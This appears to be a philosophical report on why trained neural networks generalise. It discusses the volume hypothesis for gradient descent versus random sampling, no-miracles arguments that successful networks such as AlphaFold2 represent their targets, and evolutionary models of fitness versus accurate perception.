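Mingard and colleagues wanted to know what random guessing would find with 10,000 training examples. They couldn't do this directly, so they estimated the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a random network with infinitely wide layers. The task was to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions.

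They trained a network with SGD a million times and took a million samples from the Gaussian process. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the estimated random networks. The two methods also found largely the same functions, and a few dozen of the 10³⁰ possible functions accounted for 90% of each method's results. More than half of the possible functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 images wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong.

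Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the inductive bias is in the network before training starts, and that SGD makes smaller adjustments. This supports a stronger form of the volume hypothesis, which *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes as the idea that volume is the main factor, apart from the loss, determining which networks gradient descent produces. Peleg and Hein object that Mingard's estimate assumes infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. The objection has some force, because width separated the two methods in Peleg and Hein's own experiments.

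### The dispute since 2025

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the answer can depend on the network's width and depth. They studied a simplified problem in which a network has to reconstruct a table of numbers from too few measurements, given only that the table has a simple structure. As the layers get wider, guess and check gets worse, until a network that fits the measurements is no better than one drawn without using them. Gradient descent does well on such problems, so it is provably needed when the layers are wide. But as the number of layers grows, guess and check improves until it is perfect. This is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found for depth, though in a much simpler kind of network.

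In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) found evidence against the volume hypothesis for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. When there are many more weights than examples, nearly all the classifiers that fit the data perform about equally well, and gradient descent finds one that performs better. Good classifiers are "exceedingly rare" among those that fit, although the typical one improves as the signal in the data gets stronger.

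Pakman and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. To go beyond 32 examples, they used networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1, and replaced blind guessing with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. They estimated how many networks have each combination from how strongly they had to discourage it. The table gives their results for the simplest of three networks, which had to recognise all ten digits, so random answers would score 10%.

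| Training images | Typical network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also generally shrank for the other networks and for pictures of clothes, but for a deeper network learning digits, it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues also discuss experiments by Yang and colleagues with larger training sets, in which the typical network that fitted the data often did at least as well as a carefully trained one.

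*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned clock arithmetic and then had to memorise noisy data. Networks sampled at random according to volume kept about 95% accuracy on the arithmetic, while those trained with a common form of gradient descent dropped to about 75%.

On present evidence, gradient descent clearly finds better image classifiers than guessing does when examples are scarce, and its advantage usually shrinks as examples are added. It is unknown whether this advantage disappears for large networks. Six hundred images is a small training set, and the weights of networks in practical use can take many more than two values.

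### Where the explanation has to look

If networks that survive random elimination generalise, we can explain why without directed changes, but not without an inductive bias. Without that bias, the survivors would split evenly on each case they haven't seen. Gradient descent also needs one, since its advantage over random guessing comes from favouring some of the networks that fit the data over others.

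The explanation should not stop at volume. Pakman and colleagues object that volume, as a basic explanation, is either tautological or ill-defined, because whether a network generalises depends on the new data as well as the old. Thirteen of the harbour master's 14 surviving networks predict that the quay never floods. If it stays dry when a spring tide and an onshore wind coincide, the networks that generalise have nearly all the volume, but if it floods, they have very little, even though the 14 networks are the same in both cases. Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias, which we can define without mentioning the new data.

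That leaves the question of why simple functions should be right. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that computer scientists often skip this question because preferring simplicity sounds like familiar good practice. Standard statistical theory does justify a preference for small *classes* of rules, but the rules in a small class can be arbitrarily complicated. The earlier bound based on description length holds for a similar reason. Few rules can have short descriptions in a code chosen beforehand, so the bound would hold even if the rules with the shortest descriptions were bizarre. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting an individual rule's simplicity with its accuracy on new data, and they call the supposed connection a "substantive and unargued assumption".

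Which rules count as simple also depends on the language we use to describe them. The harbour master can change her network's bias by drawing the weights differently. She knows that neither a spring tide nor an onshore wind lowers the water, so she might draw both weights and the threshold between 0 and 1. With the same data, half of the surviving networks will then predict a flood when the two coincide, instead of one in 14.

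In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) state this kind of assumption openly. They prove that if a small network can closely reproduce the right answers, a large network drawn at random from those that fit the data will probably generalise, given enough examples. The small network can be embedded in the large one in a great many ways, because many of the spare parts' weights can take almost any value as long as those parts barely affect the ones that compute the answer. The small solution therefore corresponds to a huge volume of large networks.

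Ignoring constants and logarithms, Madhow and Wang bound the error by *wdWD*/*n*, where *w* and *d* are the width and depth of the small network, *W* and *D* are those of the large one, and *n* is the number of examples. For a network 5 wide and 3 deep inside one 100 wide and 10 deep, the bound is 15,000/*n*, though the large network has about 100,000 weights. They concede that nobody could run the procedure in practice, but *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) reports results from 1,000 guessed linear networks that are consistent with a different bound for random networks. Madhow and Wang's guarantee gets weaker as the smallest adequate network gets bigger, and whether a small one exists is a fact about the world, since it depends on the task.

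### Why does the bias suit the world?

The realist answer is that the bias works because it matches some feature of the world. Mingard and colleagues remark that many of the processes people model with networks are simple. In image networks, the match is more specific. LeNet applies the same small pattern detectors all over a picture. Many similar networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch, so that moving an object slightly makes little difference. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling to a network that sorts pictures of clothes, its average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. The most accurate function they found also became more likely, both in training and in the estimate for random weights. Max-pooling partly builds into the network the fact that a coat is still a coat when it moves one pixel to the left.

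This supports only a modest realism. The fact is about how things look in pictures, so van Fraassen could count it among the observable regularities that survivors latch on to. It isn't specific to coats, since a network that recognised coats by their hangers would benefit from it just as much.

The selectionist answer is that architectures were selected too. Developers tried many designs and kept the ones whose networks did well on held-out data, so we should expect the surviving designs to have biases that suit photographs. The earlier bounds partly support this explanation. If developers compare 1,000 designs, each with one trained network, on 10,000 held-out photographs, the winning network will almost certainly do nearly as well on new photographs from the same source.

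But the selectionist answer explains why developers have a design that suits photographs, not what makes the design suit them. This is Lipton's objection about the red-haired club. The answer also helps less with a new kind of problem, because two designs that did equally well on photographs may differ on X-rays, just as the harbour master's two rules differ about the fourth kind of day. If developers tend to choose the right design, they must have a bias that suits X-rays. A selectionist can explain that bias by an earlier round of selection, but then the same question arises about the earlier round.

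A selectionist can stop the regress where van Fraassen stopped, by accepting as a brute fact that the world has regularities simple enough for such methods to find. The explanation of a network's success then includes a fact about the world that elimination did not produce.

The fact need not involve the property that gives a learned concept its name. In the photo collection where every cat is indoors, a carpet may be easier to detect than a cat because it is large and has an even texture. A bias towards simple functions would then make a network that detects carpets more likely to survive than one that detects cats.

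## Does a trained network's success show that it represents its target?

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the success of machine learning. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, thought it might bring about the triumph of antirealism, because a trained network produces "naked predictions", numbers that come with no account of what exists. If a network can predict well without such an account, perhaps physics can too. Others apply the no-miracles argument to the network instead of a theory, and conclude that it couldn't predict so well unless something inside it matched the thing it makes predictions about.

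Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel developed this second argument in 2024. They claimed only that it is as good as the no-miracles argument for theories, not that it is sound, so anyone who accepts the argument for theories should also accept it for networks. They noted that an antirealist could instead treat the conclusion about networks as a reason to reject the argument about theories.

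### One true theory in a thousand

In the original argument, a successful theory is probably true because a true theory would probably succeed and a false one probably wouldn't. Colin Howson objected in 2000 that this doesn't follow, because it leaves out how common true theories are to begin with. *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Dyck, 2023) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right 95% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. If only one person in 1,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has less than a 2% chance of having it, because healthy people with false positives far outnumber the sick.

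Similarly, suppose one theory in 1,000 is approximately true, and 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones succeed. Then about 50 false theories will succeed for every true one that does. Psillos replied that we may ignore the base rate because truth explains success and falsity doesn't. Dyck answers that having the disease likewise explains a positive test and being healthy doesn't, yet no epidemiologist would ignore how rare the disease is. The objection also weakens the antirealist argument from past theories. Even if most successful past theories were false, this may only mean that true theories were rare, and success could still be a good sign of truth.

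Several philosophers have tried to close the gap by using the success rate of a whole field. Rowbottom and colleagues follow a version by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann. Let *a* be the chance that an approximately true theory succeeds, *b* the chance that any other theory does, and *r* the proportion of all the theories in the field that succeed. If *p* is the proportion that are approximately true, then *r* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*), and so

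*p* = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In their example, *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.3, which makes *p* 0.25. Out of 100 theories, 25 are approximately true. On average, 22.5 of those succeed, as do 7.5 of the other 75. So 75% of the successful theories are approximately true, even though only 30% of all theories succeed.

This repair is attractive because historians could in principle count how often theories succeed, whereas nobody can count how often they are true. But the result depends heavily on *b*. If false theories succeeded 20% of the time instead of 10%, and the success rate stayed the same, only 43% of the successful theories would be approximately true.

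### From theories to networks

Rowbottom and colleagues have to deal with three differences between theories and networks. First, a network contains no sentences, so it is hard to see how anything in it could be true. They therefore replace truth with accuracy. A map isn't a sentence either, but it can show the course of the Nile accurately or inaccurately.

Second, some philosophers hold that one thing represents another only if somebody intends it to. Florian Boge, for example, thinks that without a human interpreter, talk of representations inside a network is at best a metaphor. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that the leading theories in philosophy of mind explain how brain states can be about things without anyone intending them to be. If those theories are right about brains, they may apply to networks too.

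Third, nobody can point to the part of a network that is its theory, but scientists don't get predictions from a theory alone either. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune's existence in 1846, he used Newton's laws, a model that treated planets as points, approximations, and a rule of thumb about the planets' spacing that isn't even roughly true in general. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that the no-miracles argument was always about the accuracy of all of these combined, not just the theory.

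Their argument for AI applies to any predictive system that scientists use. Such a system will probably succeed if it represents its target accurately, and probably fail if it doesn't. So, given the success rate of such systems, one that succeeds probably represents its target accurately.

### A network out of nowhere

Rowbottom and colleagues' main case is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. When it first entered the field's main competition, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of most atoms, while the runner-up's was 2.8. AlphaFold2 first forms a rough hypothesis about the shape, partly from related proteins, and then refines it. Rowbottom and colleagues think it would be much less likely to succeed if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for instance by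 proposing geometrically impossible shapes. They don't estimate how much less likely, and they accept that we know little about the specific hypotheses the system has learned.

But impossible shapes are an extreme kind of error. Suppose a system had learned which families of proteins fold alike but nothing about what holds a protein together. It would do well on most natural proteins, because they have relatives, but might fail on a newly designed protein that had none. It would be like an image classifier that recognises cats by the carpets they sit on, and the argument works only if such a system is unlikely to succeed.

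A selectionist might say that AlphaFold2 is accurate because training removed its errors. Rowbottom and colleagues reply, much as Leplin did about the Wimbledon finalists, that this explains how the system came to perform well, but they are asking why it performs well in its present state. AlphaFold2 would be just as accurate if it had appeared fully formed on DeepMind's servers, without any training.

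They are right about this, even though gradient descent, unlike the harbour master's test, changes what it works on, because training can affect today's outputs only through the weights it left behind. But the thought experiment shows only that the explanation lies in the present weights, not that those weights represent the target. A copy of the carpet network that appeared from nowhere would do as well as the original on photographs from the same collection, and its present weights would explain its success, even though they detect carpets rather than the target.

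The fully formed network also resembles Swampman, an imaginary creature that *What really lives in the swamp* discusses. Swampman is physically identical to the philosopher Donald Davidson but comes into being when lightning strikes a swamp. According to *teleosemantics*, what a state represents depends on what selection shaped it to do, so Swampman, who has no such history, represents nothing. Critics find this absurd because they think Swampman would see and plan like anyone else.

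Rowbottom and colleagues list teleosemantics among the theories that would allow a network to represent things. But if teleosemantics is correct, the AlphaFold2 that popped into existence would represent nothing and still predict protein shapes well, so representation could hardly explain its success. Their argument works better with a theory on which a network's present structure, or its present causal links to the world, determines what it represents.

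### Counting only the survivors

Scientists seldom adopt an AI system that has done badly in tests, so the systems they use are largely survivors. Dyck raises the corresponding problem for theories. The success rate has to cover every theory that scientists chose to test, because a theory had to succeed to be counted among our best. Dyck adds that eliminating clearly inferior theories beforehand makes a false theory in the remaining group more likely to succeed.

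An example invented for this report shows how much this can matter. Suppose scientists use 400 networks to recognise animals, and all have passed a test on held-out photographs. Of these networks, 100 respond to the animals and 300 respond to surroundings such as carpets and lawns. On new photographs from the same source, 90% of the first group and 85% of the second succeed again. That makes 345 successes, of which 90, or 26%, belong to networks that respond to animals. The figure was 25% before the new test, so success on it is very weak evidence that a network responds to animals.

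Suppose somebody observes the success rate of about 86% but assumes that networks which miss their target succeed only 10% of the time. Using the formula, they would conclude that 95% of the networks, and 99% of the successful ones, represent animals accurately. This is a mistake because the 86% was measured in networks that survived selection, whereas the 10% figure might have been right before selection.

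Counting the discarded networks too would help only a little, because a network that relies on carpets may well pass its first test. The second premise is plausible only if the test includes cases where the animal appears without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings without the animal. If a network had to recognise cats in gardens to count as successful, 10% might even be too high a success rate for networks that detect carpets.

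### Weaker and stronger versions

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, have since defended a more modest argument, which concludes that successful systems contain *quasi-representations*. These would be representations if they were also about something. Their example is GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting system. Some numbers inside such a system might rise and fall with the strength of a storm, and the forecast might depend on them, but we wouldn't have to say that they are about the storm. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel point out that antirealists can accept quasi-representations, because doing so need not commit them to very much.

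This version avoids the Swampman problem. But if a quasi-representation need only match some observable regularity, an antirealist can accept this version without conceding anything, since van Fraassen already said that surviving theories latch on to regularities. The carpet network also contains a quasi-representation, and a defender of the argument would still have to show that the quasi-representation matches cats.

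Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw a bolder conclusion in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They want to show that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by working out what it computes internally, has something real to find. They use Jacqueline Harding's definition of a representation, in which a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and researchers can cause mistakes by copying the pattern to where it doesn't belong. For example, copying the activity for a cat into the processing of a dog photograph should make the network more likely to answer "cat".

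They argue that the success of networks would be miraculous if their representations did not roughly correspond to things "in the training data (and thus in the natural world)". But a carpet detector also corresponds to something in the training data and the natural world. If every cat in a collection of photographs is on a carpet and no dog is, the carpet detector even meets Harding's three conditions for representing cats: its activity carries information about cats, the network uses it, and copying that activity into the network as it processes a dog photograph makes it classify the dog as a cat.

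Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest that their argument could explain a hypothesis by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and predict better. On this view, the networks are converging on the real structure of whatever produced the data. This is possible, but networks trained on the same photographs could also converge on incidental features of those photographs, such as carpets.

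They then apply the no-miracles argument again, to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activity in each layer, and that activity passes Harding's tests when researchers interfere with it, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not roughly describe what the network was doing. This argument is stronger than the first because researchers can interfere with a network as often as they like, and so separate things that normally occur together. But its conclusion is only about the network. If the network detects carpets instead of its target, a faithful explanation would describe it as a carpet detector.

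### Patterns from two hospitals

Pizzochero and Ratti doubt that networks achieve the kind of success that would be a miracle if they didn't represent their targets. Philosophers call a theory's success on evidence it was built to fit *accommodation*, and its success on other evidence *prediction*. Prediction matters most to realists. Machine learning researchers call every output a prediction, even the output for a training example.

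For Pizzochero and Ratti, a network's correct answer is an accommodation if training selected the network to give that answer to that input, and a prediction if it did not. They think that training selects for patterns instead of for answers to single inputs, so a right answer about a new photograph can also be an accommodation. They take their idea of a pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It takes 900 bits to list the colour of every dot in a black-and-white picture made of 900 dots. If there is a shorter description, perhaps because the dots form five evenly spaced bars, the picture contains a real pattern. In the same way, a trained network is a compact description of which answers go with which inputs. If a new input contains only patterns that the network was selected on, in their view training selected it to get that input right too.

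They illustrated this with a network that looks for breast cancer in lymph nodes. They trained it on small images of tissue from the Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, then tested it on slides they had held out and on 34,904 images from the Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a random cancerous image a higher probability of cancer than a random healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. Over five training runs, the AUC averaged 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

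Held-out images from the first hospital contain the same patterns as the training images, so Pizzochero and Ratti count correct answers about them as pure accommodations, at least in the ideal case where nothing else differs. Images from the second hospital share the patterns that separate cancerous from healthy tissue but also have patterns of their own, so correct answers about them are partly accommodation and partly prediction. A pure prediction would require an input that shares no patterns with the training images, and the network could then be right only by luck.

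They devised a *prediction score* to measure the mixture. Just before producing its output, the network turns each image into 512 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in 512 dimensions. They scale every arrow to the same length, take the average distance from a new image's arrow to those of the *k* nearest training images, and divide by the greatest distance possible. The score ranges from 0, when the new image's arrow coincides with those *k* arrows, to 1, when it is at right angles to the arrows of all the training images.

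With *k* set to 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for right answers (an angle of about 9 degrees) and 0.19 for wrong answers (about 15 degrees). Nine in ten of the right answers scored below 0.21, and none scored above 0.36. Even when the network was right, it tended to be less confident about images further from the training data (rank correlation −0.85 at *k* = 100). Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the successes are mostly accommodations, and that networks are least reliable where a success would be most like a prediction.

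They found something similar in ESM-2, a network with 650 million weights that Meta trained on protein sequences from 2021 or earlier. It fills in missing amino acids much as a language model can fill in missing words. They took 300 proteins that had entered a curated database in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and calculated scores for the 5,583 that the network filled in correctly. At *k* = 10, the median score was 0.17, and nine in ten were below 0.23. The full training set was too large to use, so they compared the new proteins with a sample of 10,000 older sequences. Adding the rest could only have lowered the scores.

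This creates a dilemma for the no-miracles argument about AI. If success means pure prediction, even networks that represent their targets accurately hardly ever succeed, so the argument's first premise is false. A realist could instead count every right answer about a new input, but some of these answers may depend on how one hospital stains its slides, which makes them weak evidence that the network represents cancer. The remaining option is to count only success under changed conditions, such as at another hospital. This is better evidence, but Pizzochero and Ratti say that these successes are still mostly accommodations, whose success is no miracle "since model selection explains it".

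### What the prediction score measures

The score compares images by the 512 numbers the network uses to represent them. Training has shaped those numbers to be similar for images with the same answer, and the network computes its answer from them. So an image that it confidently classifies as cancerous will usually have numbers close to those of training images that it classifies the same way. In an extreme case, a network might have only two possible representations, one for each answer. Every image would then score zero, including a photograph of a bicycle. A low score shows that the network represents an image much as it represents its training images, but the image itself may be quite different.

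A network with a perfect concept of cancer would also get low scores. If it responded only to cancer, and not to the stain, it would represent cancerous tissue from both hospitals identically, and every correct answer would score zero. Pizzochero and Ratti could consistently call these answers accommodations, since they allow that a network may capture the patterns of cancer. But then a low score is no evidence against the realist, because a network can get one by tracking the target.

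One of their results adds to the doubt. Depending on *k*, the median score for right answers ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 on held-out images from the first hospital, and from 0.10 to 0.19 on images from the second. They take the similarity as further evidence that the successes at the second hospital are accommodations. But the second hospital's images contain patterns that the network was never selected on, and the score was meant to reflect those patterns. The score hardly changes, even though the AUC drops from 0.98 to 0.94.

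The higher scores for wrong answers show that the score measures something, but it may be little more than uncertainty. The training images form two curved groups, one for each answer, and an image that the network can't classify clearly tends to fall between them, far from both.

The ESM-2 result is harder to interpret, because the score for a protein uses an average over all its amino acids, and such averages may be fairly similar even for unrelated proteins. We would need to know how far apart two unrelated proteins usually are before we could call 0.17 close. The remark in a footnote that most new entries in the database are relatives of old ones is more persuasive. Biologists can check this by comparing the sequences letter by letter, without using the network.

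### Is an accommodated success explained?

Even if nearly all the successes of networks are accommodations, it isn't clear that selection explains them. Training explains why a network labels its training images correctly, but a network can do that by memorising the labels, as Zhang's did with random ones, and still do no better than chance on new images.

When Pizzochero and Ratti say that training selected their network on the patterns of cancer, they assume that it learned those patterns, though it might have memorised the images instead. Their evidence is the small gap between its scores, 0.98 and 0.94. They reason that a network which works at both hospitals has presumably found something the hospitals share. This inference is sensible, but it is also the one realists make, from success to a match with something in the world. Pizzochero and Ratti remain neutral about realism, but they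 say that success under changed conditions should raise our confidence that a network has captured the patterns we care about.

A realist can therefore accept that the network's success at the second hospital is an accommodation and still ask why a network trained at one hospital works at another. A good answer is that training selected the network on patterns the two hospitals share, but this explanation depends on the shared patterns as much as on the selection.

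Pizzochero and Ratti are more convincing when they say that held-out data from the same source proves little, which is true however we define accommodation. Even success at a second hospital leaves some doubt about which shared pattern the network found. The tumour cells in a lymph node are usually larger than the lymphocytes around them, so a network that responded to large cells could do well at both hospitals. It might then mistake macrophages, which are also large, for cancer.

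### Networks that nobody reads

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval doubts that an ordinary network is a scientific representation, however well it predicts. Scientists use a representation to reason about its target. For example, an astronomer can let one ball in a mechanical model of the solar system stand for Mars, turn the handle, and infer something about Mars from where the ball ends up. By contrast, people using a typical network put in data and read off the answer without interpreting the weights or anything else in between. A single weight has no agreed meaning, and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

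Other philosophers think that trained networks do represent their targets. Emily Sullivan argued in 2023 that they do so as highly simplified toy models do, and *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) likewise concludes that networks are best understood as highly idealised models. Kieval agrees that building a network involves idealisation, but replies that people who use a toy model know what its parts stand for. If we relaxed the definition of representation so that drawing any conclusion from a model's output counted as using one, networks would qualify, but the word might then mean very little.

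This is a different standard from tracking. A network could learn a concept that responds perfectly to cats, and not to carpets, without helping a scientist reason about cats. A textbook diagram of an atom is useful for reasoning, but it doesn't respond to atoms at all. So Kieval gives no reason to think that networks fail to track their targets.

The objection does show that the no-miracles argument is much weaker when applied to networks. Someone who accepts the argument for physics concludes that electrons exist, but someone who accepts it for AlphaFold2 concludes only that the system represents proteins accurately, and learns nothing about proteins that wasn't already in its outputs. Rowbottom and colleagues admit that their argument doesn't establish how the system represents its target. Kieval doubts that examining its internal representations would be enough, because this may explain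 how a network works without giving scientists a model they can use to reason about the target.

Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers built in some theory of the target. AlphaFold2's designers, for example, made it respect the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two amino acids can't be greater than the sum of their distances from a third. When such constraints fit what scientists know about the target, they give some reason to expect the network to learn structure that generalises, even if nobody can read what it has learned. A standard architecture gives less reason to expect this.

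This also affects Pizzochero and Ratti's answer to an objection. General relativity correctly predicted that the sun would bend starlight, but the theory also depended on patterns in data Einstein already had, so its success might seem to be mostly accommodation too. They reply that Einstein was guided by principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, while the constraints on a network are generic. This is a fair description of the tumour network, but it fits AlphaFold2 less well because its designers added constraints of their own. By the same reasoning, some of AlphaFold2's successes should count partly as predictions. The triangle inequality can't account for much of this predictive success, because it holds for any three points in space. It rules out impossible shapes, but the network still has to learn from data which possible shape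 a protein takes.

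## When does selection favour concepts that track the world?

A mouse that flees only from the smell of cats gets eaten once some cats have no scent, while one that responds to cats themselves still runs away. Selection may therefore favour concepts that track the world, so selection and tracking need not be rival explanations of success. Some researchers think their theorems show that natural selection drives accurate perception to extinction, while others think theirs show that any sufficiently capable agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment. These results conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about what an agent must be able to do to survive.

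### Frogs and ponds

Suppose a frog repeatedly comes across two ponds at random and picks one to lay its eggs in. The ponds have depths from 1 to 6, all equally common. Medium depths are best, because shallow ponds dry out and deep ones contain fish. The payoffs for depths 1 to 6 are 0, 3, 6, 6, 3 and 0.

One frog sees only "little" water (depths 1 to 3) or "much" (4 to 6). Both kinds of pond are worth 3 on average, so this frog averages 3, the same as a blind frog. Another frog sees only "good" ponds (3 and 4) or "bad" ones (the rest). Good ponds are worth 6, and bad ones 1.5 on average. At least one of the two ponds is good 5/9 of the time, so this frog averages 5/9 × 6 + 4/9 × 1.5 = 4. It leaves more offspring than the first frog even though it can't tell the shallowest ponds from the deepest.

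Now suppose that frogs also need to hide from herons, and that the payoff for hiding in a pond equals its depth. The good and bad ponds both have an average depth of 3.5, so the second frog's concept is useless for hiding, and that frog averages 3.5, no better than a blind frog. The first frog averages 4.25, provided it knows which goal it currently has.

If the two goals come up equally often, the second frog still does slightly better overall, because two percepts are too few to serve both goals well. With three percepts, the first frog does better.

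| What the frog can tell apart | Eggs | Hiding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little, much | 3.00 | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Good, bad | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| Good (3–4), fair (2 and 5), bad (1 and 6) | 4.33 | 3.50 | 3.92 |
| Shallow (1–2), medium (3–4), deep (5–6) | 4.00 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The extra percept makes the frog that sees good, fair and bad ponds better at laying eggs, but this frog still hides no better than a blind one. Its concepts track something real, how well a pond suits frog eggs, but they don't track depth, so they don't help with a goal that depends on depth in a different way.

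### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that human perception resembles the good-and-bad frog's. In his interface theory, the objects we see are like the icons on a computer desktop, which help us use the machine while hiding how it works. Hoffman and his coauthors (Mark et al., 2010) argued that an animal needs less information if its perception hides the truth, which saves it time and energy. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues then tried to prove, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, that selection works against accurate perception in general.

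"Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception" compares two strategies an animal could use to choose between things it perceives imperfectly. An animal using the Truth strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each percept, then chooses the percept whose likeliest cause is worth most. An animal using the Fitness-only strategy averages the worth of all the possible causes of each percept, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

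In their example, there are three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The first makes up one seventh of the supply, and the others make up three sevenths each. Each food gives an animal one of two percepts, A or B. The most likely cause of A is the food worth 4, and the most likely cause of B is the food worth 3, so Truth chooses A. But B comes from the food worth 20 in a fifth of cases, while A does in only one case in 13. The average payoff is 5 for A and 6.6 for B, so Fitness-only chooses B and does better.

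The theorem generalises this. Across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities for *n* percepts, the chance that Fitness-only does strictly better and drives Truth to extinction is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This bound is 80% for 11 percepts and 98% for 101. By definition, Fitness-only chooses the percept with the highest average payoff, so Truth can at best match it by making the same choice. Prakash and colleagues count *n* ways for the two to agree, out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways of pairing percepts. The chance of agreement is therefore 2/(*n* − 1), and subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

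This count treats the two choices as unrelated, which is reasonable only if payoffs vary at random from one state to the next. If similar ponds have similar payoffs, the payoff of the most likely pond is a good guide to the average payoff, and the two strategies will often agree. If each percept has only one possible cause, they always agree.

A more serious problem is that both animals have the same percepts, and the theorem compares two ways of acting on them. The winning strategy uses more information about the world, since it needs the probability of every possible cause and not just the most likely one. It does better with the three foods because it takes the rare, valuable one into account. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that selection favours ignoring the facts.

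The published abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* presents the theorem as conditional. If we assume that perception involves inferring states of the objective world, a strategy that doesn't try to estimate the true state does better than one that does. Prakash and colleagues think we should therefore give up the assumption. But their Fitness-only animal also calculates the probabilities of states of the world, so its success depends on the same assumption. They add that the theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both animals face the same payoffs at any moment. They are right about the two ways of choosing, but the theorem holds the percepts fixed, so it doesn't show which percepts an animal should have when its goals change.

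Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) come closer to that question in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. They show that when there are many states, a payoff function chosen at random from all possible ones will almost never preserve a structure such as an ordering. For example, if six depths had six different payoffs, only 2 of the 720 possible arrangements would rise or fall steadily with depth. An animal that saw only payoffs would therefore usually lose the order of the depths. But this result concerns a single payoff function, and the frogs needed to know about depth because they had two.

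### Several goals and one set of percepts

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Martínez rebuilt Hoffman's model and then made the animal's situation slightly more complicated. In the original model, a cue such as a banana's colour takes a value between 0 and 1. The animal's senses convert this value into one of four ranked signals, and the animal picks the item with the highest signal. If the best bananas have values in the middle of the range, an animal whose signals preserve the order of the colours earns at most 0.48 on average, while an animal with the best interface signals earns 0.67.

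The new version is based on bark beetles, which choose trees by their smell and bark colour. Martínez assumed that the ideal smell strength is 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light ones. Signals that preserve the order of the smells now get a payoff of 0.66, against 0.44 for the best interface signals. They do better unless the two ideal values are within about 0.15 of each other. A beetle can't judge a tree from its smell or its bark alone, so it does best when its sense of smell registers how strong the smell is and it decides only after seeing the bark.

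The comparison is a little unfair. Beetles with order-preserving signals choose the weakest smell among dark trees and the strongest among light ones, while those with interface signals always choose the same top signal, so some of the order-preserving beetles' advantage must come from changing their choice rule. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues avoided this problem in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) by letting every simulated animal work out which percept was better for its current goal.

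Berke and colleagues simulated animals that saw 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. They counted perception as veridical, or accurate, if a single cutoff separated the red amounts from the green ones. Animals that earned more left more offspring, which inherited their parent's percepts with occasional mutations. When the animals had one goal, accurate perception was the most common kind at the end of only 8% of the simulations. The figure rose to 12% with five goals, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000.

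Two goals were enough to favour accurate perception if they differed sufficiently. Accurate perception won about 10% of the simulations when the payoffs for the two goals overlapped almost completely, 91% when they overlapped by half, and 100% when they overlapped by a tenth. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, similarly find that Hoffman's model favours animals whose perception is at least partly accurate once changes in the environment are added.

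Berke and colleagues' result depends on the animal's percepts staying the same when its goal changes. If a frog's goals could change how a pond looked to it, the frog could have one interface for laying eggs and another for hiding from herons. For support, they point to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to somebody who has just measured them. Psychologists disagree about how far goals affect perception, and Berke and colleagues claim only that selection favours accurate perception if goals don't affect it.

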